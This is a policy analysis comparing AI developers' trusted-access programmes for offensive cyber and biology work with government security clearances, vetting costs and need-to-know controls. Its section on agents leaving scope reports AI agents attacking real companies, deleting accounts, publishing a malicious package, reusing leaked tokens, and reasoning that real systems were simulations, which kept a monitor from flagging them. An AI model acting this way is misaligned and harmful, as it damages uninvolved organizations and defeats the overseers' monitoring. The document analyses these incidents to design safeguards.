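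This approval would cover only the firm's own systems. To use Claude for clients, the firm would have to apply again and register the work as a "managed service", in which its staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished reports or repairs that the staff have checked. The client may not send prompts or see the model's raw answers. The firm needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme if it starts serving clients without approval.

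OpenAI's rules suit the firm less well. The firm could apply for Daybreak Red, which permits penetration testing, including on other parties' systems if the owner has explicitly authorized it. But OpenAI limits Daybreak to an organization's internal security work and excludes security services sold to others, which are the firm's whole business. OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. Unless it were admitted to that program, the firm could use Red only on its own systems.

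A power company has more choices. Its security staff would normally get Defense Access from Anthropic and Daybreak Blue from OpenAI. An in-house red team could apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. It would have to name its leader and approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its skill, such as certificates, published research or a redacted report. The company would also have to supply its listing in an official register for the sector and prove that it has a security programme. A legal security obligation on the power industry is enough proof. At OpenAI, the team would apply for Daybreak Red, and then for GPT-6 Cyber if it needed the stronger model.

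Specialized Access would make sense only if the team tests the systems that control the grid and can name tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic also offers help that doesn't depend on attacking anything, through the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program it announced in October (Anthropic, 2026). The program provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect industrial equipment. For a utility with a small security team, an on-site engineer may help more than a higher access tier.

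An applicant's location and customers can also affect the decision. In October Anthropic said it considers whether a government could compel an organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Government red teams can still apply for Red Team Access with much the same evidence as company teams.

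### Project Glasswing

The power company may already hold Specialized Access without having applied for it. Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join, for a total of roughly 200. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

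In October Anthropic moved its existing partners to the Specialized tier, with no new review for current models. It had picked those partners because many people depend on their software, whereas a new Specialized applicant has to show that it needs to attack critical systems. A company can therefore qualify as a partner without having any such need.

Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, as The Hacker News reported, and that its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. It rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical severity. Because the figures rely on a survey of only some partners, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

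The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which examines Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws.

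These counts cover different software from the 129,000, so they don't contradict it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Outsiders therefore can't check most of Anthropic's total. The ledger probably undercounts repairs too, since VulnCheck traced 442 published CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442. This is weak evidence against the project, because its purpose is to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them.

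VulnCheck's criticism of the repair rate is stronger, because defenders waste their head start if they find flaws but don't fix them in time. Anthropic had already identified checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in June, and in October it accepted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June it had estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Glasswing reached about 200, which helps explain why Anthropic replaced hand-picked partners with an application form.

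### Biology and the institution's record

In biology, OpenAI offers approved organizations GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and has a related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, for work on defences against biological threats. Existing oversight helps the developer more here than in cybersecurity, because a biologist who wants to make or alter an organism usually needs a laboratory, which already has staff who monitor the work done there. A skilled hacker can work alone with a laptop, and an employer's name may reveal little about what she does outside work.

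In the United States, an institution that receives federal health-research money for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have a biosafety committee review that work. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI screens the people who handle them. A developer that accepts a good biosafety record as evidence relies on these checks, which it couldn't easily carry out itself. It also gains an organization that can supervise the user and could lose its own funding and licence if something goes wrong.

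This is a better check on organizations than on the people inside them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. His laboratory's credentials would have satisfied almost any developer. Biosafety committees also concentrate on experiments, while the clearest measured gain from AI for novices has been in analysis done at a computer. An institution's record can reasonably replace much of the check on an applicant's purpose and facilities, but the developer still needs to know which employee is making each request.

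### Programme features and their clearance equivalents

The first six features below have rough counterparts in government secrecy, but the last four have none, mostly because they depend on the developer running the model or selling it as a service.

| Programme feature | Nearest clearance equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and business checks | Background investigation | Developers mostly vet the organization and leave it to vouch for its staff |
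| Defense, Red Team and Specialized; Blue and Red | Confidential, Secret and Top Secret | The tiers follow the user's work more than the harm a leak would do |
| Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Compartment | OpenAI approves an organization instead of an individual reader |
| Named teams of up to 75 or 25 people | The small list of readers in a special access program | Anthropic sets the same maximum for every organization in a tier |
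| Proof of authority over the systems under test | Need-to-know | The limit applies to targets instead of information |
| Acceptance of the programme's terms | Nondisclosure agreement | The developer's usual penalty is loss of access |
| Application on a person's own initiative | None | A US clearance requires a sponsoring agency or employer |
| Separate approval for each service to clients | None | An export licence for a stated use is closer |
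| Looser safeguards that users switch on when needed | None | A cleared person can't switch off what they know |
| Loss of access for the whole company when it exceeds its user limit | None | The developer can restore access as soon as the number falls |

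## Vetting people and organizations: method, accuracy and cost

The US government investigates each person who needs a clearance, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly check the organization that applies and let it vouch for its staff. A Top Secret investigation costs thousands of dollars and takes months. Before adopting any part of that process, a developer should estimate how many more attackers it would catch and how many honest users it would delay.

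### From sponsor to continuous vetting

A security clearance begins with sponsorship, which at an intelligence agency means a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The candidate then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination. Investigators read the candidate's credit report and search other agencies' files. For the highest clearances, they also interview the candidate and people who know them.

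The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

In the next step, adjudication, an official weighs the results under 13 guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven concern character and weaknesses that someone could exploit: sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime. The last three cover handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

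Few of these lead to automatic refusal. An adjudicator who finds large debts, for example, considers how they arose and whether the candidate is paying them off. But an adjudicator who remains in doubt must refuse, because doubts are resolved in favour of national security. Officials who doubt whether a document needs to be classified, by contrast, must leave it unclassified.

Until recently, investigators re-examined people with clearances every few years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform. Continuous vetting has replaced them. Computers keep checking criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new.

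The number of pending investigations prompted by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reports that contractors have complained that they get no reliable estimate of how long an alert will take to resolve. Until it is resolved, the employee may be unable to move to a new project.

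### The pathogen check

People who work with the most dangerous pathogens go through a simpler check, the FBI's security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines it as an electronic records check against disqualifiers Congress wrote into law. Before the check, a registered laboratory must still sponsor the person by naming them as having a legitimate need for access.

The applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. According to the FBI (2024), an analyst then searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases to see whether the applicant is a "restricted person". Restricted persons include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. The check does not include interviews with neighbours or an assessment of the applicant's character.

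Very few people fail the Federal Select Agent Program's assessments. The program denied access to 16 people in 2022, when 8,516 assessments were active, and to 18 in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). This may be because laboratories don't put forward people who would fail, or because few trained scientists have disqualifying records. In either case, a records check would not screen out someone who has bad intentions but a clean record.

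A fixed list allows quick decisions only once the office runs properly. The FBI set up its assessment unit in April 2003, and by November it had 3,855 pending applications, 628 of them more than 45 days old. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the unit had reduced the backlog to 401 by the following June. AI developers should expect similar trouble at the start, but seven months would be too long to fix it, because by AISI's latest measurements defenders would have at most that long before an open-weight model caught up.

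### What a company can copy

A developer can imitate every step of a clearance, but usually without the government's records or legal powers.

| Government step | What a developer can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Require an employer to apply and name its team | A sponsor for independent researchers |
| Questionnaire | Ask about identity, work and customers | The criminal penalty for lying to a federal agency |
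| Records search | Check company registers, certificates, sanctions lists and, with consent, court and credit records | FBI fingerprint files, intelligence files, immigration records |
| Interviews | Call clients and former employers | The standing of a federal investigator |
| Adjudication | Publish criteria and train reviewers | Little, though the 13 guidelines suit spies better than hackers |
| Continuous vetting | Watch what users ask the model to do | Alerts about arrests and debts |

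A candidate who knowingly lies on Standard Form 86, the US security clearance questionnaire, risks up to five years in prison, and that threat can deter some people from lying or from applying. Anthropic's deterrent is weaker. Someone who lies to it breaks a contract and may commit fraud, but a prosecutor would have to decide to pursue the case, and an applicant abroad may be out of reach.

Developers can partly make up for this by relying on evidence that the applicant doesn't control. Anthropic asks for links to public registers and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It is less strict about the people behind the company, because an organization seeking Red Team Access has to attest that it carries out background checks, and Anthropic takes its word. At the top tier, the US government helps review Specialized applicants, which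 could make these checks more reliable because officials can search files that companies aren't allowed to see.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even with better records, screening for rare offenders can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of polygraph screening for employees, gives the example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The council assumed a more accurate test than any real polygraph was likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, about 200 for each spy caught. A more lenient setting reduces the false alarms to 39, but eight of the ten spies then pass.

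The test is more useful in a group with a larger share of guilty people. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, at least 83 per cent of those who fail the same test are guilty, compared with at most 5 per cent of the employees who fail. The National Research Council concluded that the base rate, the share of guilty people in the group, affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy or setting does. The same applies to any check of similar accuracy, whether it uses a polygraph or certificates.

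Let *p* be the share of applicants who are attackers, *s* the share of attackers that a check flags, and *f* the share of honest applicants that it flags. Then:

false alarms per attacker caught = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*)

In the polygraph example, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, which gives the 200 false alarms per spy.

Nobody has published the share of attackers among applicants to trusted-access programmes, or the accuracy of either company's reviewers. This example assumes a programme with 10,000 applicants and, generously, reviewers who flag 80 per cent of attackers and only 5 per cent of honest applicants.

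| Attackers among applicants | Caught | Missed | Honest applicants flagged | False alarms per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 500 | 62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 500 | 625 |

The share of attackers may well be higher among applicants than among government employees, because attackers have a reason to seek out the programme and don't need a job offer to apply. A higher share would make each flag more likely to be correct, but more attackers would also get in. If 10 of 10,000 applicants were attackers and reviewers caught eight of them, they could flag at most eight of the 9,990 honest applicants to keep false alarms to one per attacker caught, and no check based on documents is likely to be that precise.

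If the programme rejected everyone it flagged, it would turn away 500 defenders to stop eight attackers. The National Research Council advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and a developer could treat a flag the same way. Suppose a second reviewer, as accurate as the first, spends four hours on each of the 508 flagged applications at $100 an hour. This would cost about $200,000 and cut the number of defenders rejected from 500 to 25. It would also let in more attackers, on average 3.6 of the ten instead of two.

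That calculation assumes the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A front company with a real registration and one or two genuine certificates would probably fool both.

Attackers can also try again. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to a testing firm that forgot a document. But if each attempt had an independent 80 per cent chance of failing, an attacker who applied three times would have a 49 per cent chance of being approved. Reviewers would presumably remember an earlier application in the same name, but they might not connect it with one from a new company.

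Vetting is still worth having for deterrence and accountability rather than detection. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening might deter some wrongdoers from applying and prompt others to confess, even though it caught few. With a hosted model, the developer can also tie every logged request to a verified person or company. If an approved user starts attacking hospitals, the developer can close the right account and give the user's name to the police. An identity check alone achieves much of this.

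The council also warned that managers who trust a screening test too much may relax other precautions. For an access programme, this would mean monitoring approved users less closely because they had passed.

### Prices and queues

DCSA's current prices, set in a notice to federal agencies (DCSA, 2025), took effect on 1 October 2026. The table shows these prices with average times from mid-2026. The contractor's wait runs from the start of the paperwork to the final decision.

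| Level | Investigation only | With adjudication | Average investigation | Contractor's total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (low-risk jobs, no clearance) | $197 | $338 | – | – |
| Tier 3 (Secret) | $455 | $735 | 57 days | 197 days |
| Tier 5 (Top Secret) | $5,890 | $6,240 | 82 days | 243 days |

Continuous vetting costs another $6.95 a month for each person, or $7.90 with adjudication.

Top Secret vetting costs much more than Secret vetting, mostly because of human labour. DCSA charges $10 for an FBI fingerprint check, $12 for a credit check and $48 for state criminal records, but $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the candidate. A developer that wants more than records checks can therefore expect much higher costs.

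The longest part of a contractor's wait is adjudication, which follows the investigation. ClearanceJobs reports that it takes 126 days for Top Secret and 117 for Secret. Automating the checks therefore won't help developers much if files still have to wait for a reviewer. In June 2026 DCSA said that AI was taking some background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official quoted in the article said the agency uses AI for very small decisions that then go to a human. Average times for that quarter were still weeks and months.

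None of these times is fully reliable. GAO found that 86 per cent of the timeliness figures it analysed for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. Much of the government's reporting to Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait. Since spring 2026 the Performance Accountability Council has counted all cases instead of only the fastest 90 per cent, which makes the averages longer but more representative.

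The size of the backlog is also uncertain. DCSA had about 117,000 pending cases at the end of 2025, 56 per cent fewer than in January, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). The backlog had grown again by the quarter ending in June 2026, but the council published two figures for it, 121,000 in its main report and more than 152,000 in the supplement.

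Enrollment in continuous vetting gives a rough estimate of the number of cleared people. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractors are enrolled with DCSA, about a quarter of the total, which implies some 3.9 million people overall. That figure may include some people in positions of public trust who hold no clearance.

Agencies reported spending just over $983 million on clearance investigations in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). They had reported $1.5 billion for 2021 and about $300 million for 2023, and the office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting. In its report for fiscal year 2017, summarized by infoDOCKET (2018), the office estimated that the whole classification system cost over $18.39 billion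 a year. Although the years differ, investigations look like a small part of the cost of secrecy, most of which goes on protecting the information afterwards.

Anthropic's target times for access decisions are far shorter than the government's waits. The company aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past two weeks. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

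### A budget for 10,000 users

Three regimes are worth comparing: an identity check for each user, a review of each organization's evidence, and a full investigation of each person. The comparison needs some assumptions:

- A commercial check of an ID document and a selfie costs $5.
- The users belong to 500 organizations with 20 users each. Reviewing one organization takes ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour, and each user also has an identity check.
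- A full investigation costs what DCSA charges with adjudication, plus a year of continuous vetting. DCSA doesn't sell these to AI companies, so the price is only a yardstick.
- A defender costs an employer $800 per working day and gets 5 per cent more done with access. Each working day of waiting therefore costs $40 per person, or $400,000 for all 10,000.
- Waiting stops being costly once an open-weight model matches the restricted ability, four to seven months after release.

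| Regime | Vetting cost per user | Vetting cost for 10,000 | Wait | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | $5 | $50,000 | 2 days | $0.8 million |
| Organizational evidence | $55 | $550,000 | 2 weeks | $4 million |
| Full investigation, Secret level | $830 | $8.3 million | 197 days | $35–56 million |
| Full investigation, Top Secret level | $6,335 | $63.3 million | 243 days | $35–61 million |

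Waiting costs more than vetting in every regime except the last. For organizational evidence, waiting costs about seven times as much as vetting, and it would still cost more if access made defenders only 1 per cent more productive. Under these assumptions, if a developer halved the two-week wait by spending another $500,000 on reviewers, it would save defenders $2 million.

A full investigation would also finish too late. A defender who applied on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and waited 243 days would get an answer in early May 2027. By then, if the lag AISI reported between closed and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model will have caught up with Astra.

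The government has the same difficulty with its own cyber defenders. In September 2026, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearances to join the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

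To reduce the damage from delays, an agency can quickly check the most informative records, make a preliminary determination, and let the recruit start work while the investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers don't have to wait for the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Similarly, Anthropic gives applicants for a higher tier access to the lower one during the review.

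Developers could also vet people before a model exists. An investigation covers the person, so even one that takes eight months can be used for every later model, with continuous vetting at $95 a year. That might justify investigating the few people who would use the most dangerous abilities. If 200 organizations each filled all 25 Specialized places, investigating their 5,000 users would cost about $3.7 million at the Secret level and $31 million at Top Secret. The Secret-level investigation seems the better choice, because attackers are rare and false alarms would still be a problem at Top Secret.

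### Who should pay

When an agency hires someone who needs a clearance, the agency, not the candidate, pays DCSA. Scientists who need the pathogen assessment usually pay a small fee because local police charge for fingerprinting, according to the FBI's instructions.

AI developers have good reason to pay for ordinary reviews themselves. They sell the access and decide how many reviewers to hire, so they should bear some of the burden of a slow queue. If they charged applicants the full price of an investigation, banks would pay it, but volunteer maintainers of open-source software would drop out, and many of them look after code that the banks depend on. A small fee might discourage careless or automated applications, but it wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service.

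A developer that approves its own customers earns money from each one, so it may be tempted to approve too many or to spend too little on checking them. An outside auditor could recheck a random sample of approvals and publish the error rate, which would also supply the accuracy figures that nobody has now.

The government should pay for searches of its own records, at least for the top tier. Only officials can run them, and the public benefits if a search keeps a hostile applicant away from tools for attacking power grids.

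### Moving an approval from one laboratory to another

A security firm that wants to use both Claude and GPT-6 Astra for offensive work has to apply twice, with mostly the same documents. The obvious remedy is for each developer to accept the other's approval, as government agencies accept each other's security clearances under what the government calls reciprocity.

The U.S. government's record with security clearances gives little reason to expect quick results. The government has common guidelines, and one agency conducts nearly all the investigations, but the U.S. Intelligence Community tells candidates that the process takes nine to 12 months on average and that an existing clearance may not speed it up. In January 2024, GAO reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no reliable data on how often agencies honoured each other's clearances.

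Transfers can be fast where the records are in one place. DCSA reported that within the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepting someone who already had the necessary vetting took two days on average in the spring of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council has no equivalent figure for the rest of the executive branch. It is waiting for improvements to a shared computer system, and GAO found that the system's unreliable schedule was likely to keep affecting its milestones.

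AI companies have no common guidelines, and their tiers don't match. Anthropic will consider work for clients within its programme, while OpenAI sends such work to a separate programme. Approval doesn't even transfer between a customer's Claude account and Claude Console account, because Anthropic treats them as separate organizations and requires a separate application for each.

If one developer's approval counted everywhere, attackers would apply to whichever developer had the weakest checks. But separate vetting gives attackers more chances. If two developers each stop 80 per cent of attackers, and their mistakes are unrelated, an attacker who applies to both has a 36 per cent chance of being approved by at least one. With a single shared check of the same quality, the chance is 20 per cent, though an attacker who passed would have access to both models.

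The developers could share verified facts while each decides which tier those facts justify. A shared record might include a named firm's valid registration, the genuine certificates held by two of its testers, and the date of the last check. Each developer would still ask for proof of authority over the systems under test, which varies by job. Sharing refusals would be riskier, because most of the people a check flags are honest, and one company's mistake could shut a defender out of every leading model.

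## Confining approved users to what their work requires

Vetting can establish that a penetration tester is honest and works for a real company, but not which systems she should attack this week. For a similar reason, US agencies require people to have both a clearance and a work-related need to know the specific information. Millions of Americans hold clearances, so without the second requirement, millions of people could read the same secret.

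In everyday work, the colleague who holds a classified file decides whether someone else needs to see it, and colleagues tend to be obliging. A compartment gives that decision to the office that runs it, which keeps a list of names and adds a person only if the job requires it. A security officer "reads in" the newcomer with a briefing on what the compartment protects, and the newcomer signs a further nondisclosure agreement. The files usually stay in a secured room where phones are banned, and on a separate computer network. When the job ends, the officer takes the name off the list. Special access programs use stricter versions of these measures, and the government doesn't acknowledge some of the programs.

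### The Bell-LaPadula model

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secrets of several levels and serve users with different clearances. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organization MITRE, turned the rules for paper files into mathematics that a computer could apply. Each user *u* has a level *L*(*u*), such as Secret, and a set of compartments *C*(*u*). Each object *o*, usually a file, also has a level and a set. The computer enforces two rules:

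- *u* may read *o* only if *L*(*u*) ≥ *L*(*o*) and *C*(*u*) contains every compartment in *C*(*o*).
- *u* may write to *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≥ *L*(*u*) and *C*(*o*) contains every compartment in *C*(*u*).

Suppose two users have Secret clearances, one with the set {cyber} and the other with {biology}.

| File | {cyber} user | {biology} user |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice: Unclassified, { } | Read only | Read only |
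| Attack code: Secret, {cyber} | Read and write | Nothing |
| Pathogen protocol: Secret, {biology} | Nothing | Read and write |
| Study of attacks on laboratories: Secret, {cyber, biology} | Add only | Add only |

Promoting the {cyber} user to Top Secret wouldn't let them read the pathogen protocol, because a higher level never makes up for a missing compartment. The oddest result is that both users may add to the study but neither may read it.

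The ban on writing downward is meant to control the analyst's software. A program runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so hidden instructions could make it copy a secret file into a public one. The rule blocks that copy however trustworthy the analyst is, though it can't stop the analyst from repeating a secret aloud.

### What carries over to an AI model

An access programme's tiers resemble security levels, and fields such as cybersecurity and biology resemble compartments. Anthropic's programme follows the read rule in one respect, because approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place.

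Workspaces and roles limit access in the way a compartment's list does. Anthropic advises companies to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. Only the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access should get Specialized Access, and employees who do no security work should get no added access. Combined with capped seats, named teams and separate approval for serving clients, this comes close to need-to-know. Team plans are looser because Defense Access on them applies to every user. A company with 30 employees on such a plan, two of them security engineers, gives 28 people access they don't need. Letting Team customers choose which users get it would fix this.

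The read rule is harder to copy because it depends on files that are already labeled. A general model has no separate files on attack code and pathogens, since the same weights produce answers about both. So a classifier has to label each request and answer as it appears, and it sometimes mislabels them, as it did with the question about git hooks.

The write rule would defeat the programme's purpose, because everything a red team learned from the model would carry the {cyber} label and nobody could put it in a public patch. Governments let certain officials declassify information, and the nearest equivalent at Anthropic is the staff check on results in a managed service.

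Labels also can't capture purpose, which depends on who owns the target machine and whether they agreed to the attack.

### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

Secrecy officers have long had trouble with what they call the compilation problem, in which harmless facts reveal something sensitive when they are collected. The Obama administration's order on classified information lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that merits classification and that no single item reveals.

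Such a rule is hard to enforce when the individual pieces of information are public. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months, until a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case.

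Morland had to assemble the pieces himself, but an AI model can do that for its user. Someone might ask a model to list the programs running on a server, then to explain a published flaw in one of them, then to write a script that copies files to another machine. Each request is routine, but together they can amount to an attack on the server. A classifier that judges requests one at a time may pass all three. One that reads the whole session is more likely to catch the attack, unless the user splits the task across accounts.

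But reading the whole session doesn't show whether an attack is malicious, because an honest penetration test follows the same sequence. The developer needs facts from outside the conversation to tell whether the system's owner agreed to the attack.

### Checking purpose as well as identity

A developer can require proof of authority over the system being tested, have the user declare the scope of the test, and compare the logs with that scope.

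A letter of authorization is easy to forge, so technical proof is better. When customers link a cloud account, Anthropic has them run a command to verify that they administer it. A developer could similarly ask the user to place a random code on the server they want to test. This would stop an intruder who is still trying to get in, though not one who already controls the server.

Penetration testers already agree a written scope with the system's owner, usually covering the machines, accounts, methods and dates. Suppose a tester declares two servers, to be tested on weekdays from 7 to 18 December. A scan by Claude of one of those servers on 9 December matches the scope, but a scan of a third machine or a scan on a Sunday doesn't. Software can check the log against the scope without judging how dangerous the code is, so it should make fewer mistakes than a classifier. The developer should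 still ask before suspending anyone, because the tester may have mistyped an address or the owner may have extended the test.

Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that they have advance approval, but this approval covers only their routine. Its published application requirements don't include a list of targets for every test. Adding this requirement would take little effort, since a competent team already has such a list.

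Organizations exempt from data retention leave no logs to compare afterwards, so the check would have to run during the session or on the customer's own systems. A developer's logs also will not show what happens to code that a user copies out and runs by hand.

### When the agent leaves the scope

Even if an approved user stays within scope, an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own, sometimes for many hours) may not. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

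Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its fictional target for most of the session, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, so it downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident with extra evidence inserted.

| Evidence added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still acted on the real system |
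|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

Showing that the attack was unauthorized made a large difference, but showing that the target was real made almost none. This is encouraging for declared scopes, but a scope should list addresses rather than names. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar mistake, in which one of its models attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target.

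Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept calling the internet a simulation. When Anthropic first reported the incident in July, it largely accepted this explanation, but by September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent during the incident.

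Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted for nearly 1,900 actions, so a single warning at the start might soon have lost its effect. But these replays began when the model was already close to causing harm, and stating the scope from the outset might work better.

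A separate simulation did state the scope, but the task's only solution lay outside it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which members of the Cyber Verification Program can use. Real-world rates are probably lower, because the testing software was designed to provoke misbehaviour. The two newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

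In two of the incidents, the model looked elsewhere after losing contact with its assigned target. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The other was an internal research model. When Anthropic replayed its run and gave it a permitted way to quit, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. Giving the model a working way to end the task is one of the easiest precautions a red team can take.

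Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but red teams do give it that instruction. Anthropic also found that the cyber classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, largely because they block offensive exercises in general. Red Team Access removes most of that protection.

One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews sessions afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. A scope check should therefore rely on what the agent does and which machines it contacts, and disregard its explanations.

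The scope should also list the outside services and accounts an agent may use, as well as its targets. In July the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a prompt listing the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. The institute had left internet access on so that they could download tools, but hadn't told them how they could use it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet.

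*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether its training had taught GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope of its assignment. OpenAI gave the model a difficult task surrounded by supporting services that were deliberately easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no violations.

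This is a large improvement, but the test draws on the July breach of Hugging Face and so resembles a failure OpenAI already knew about. In its Astra system card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Bell and LaPadula dealt with untrustworthy software by having the computer enforce the rules. A red team can similarly use a firewall that lets the agent connect only to addresses in the declared scope. Anthropic already requires outbound network controls in its upper tiers, though it relies on customers to attest to them. The firewall has to cover the targets as well as the agent's machine, because the internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking. Restricting the targets may be impractical in a live company network, where they need their normal connections, so the team would also have to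 watch the logs and be ready to stop the agent.

### The cost of keeping information apart

Compartments can also keep information from people who need it. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, held a US visa, and that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001. That month an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator that he couldn't join the search for al-Mihdhar because the lead came from intelligence files. The 9/11 Commission found that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. Al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001.

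In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission criticized need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that agencies penalized people for disclosing too much but rarely rewarded them for sharing.

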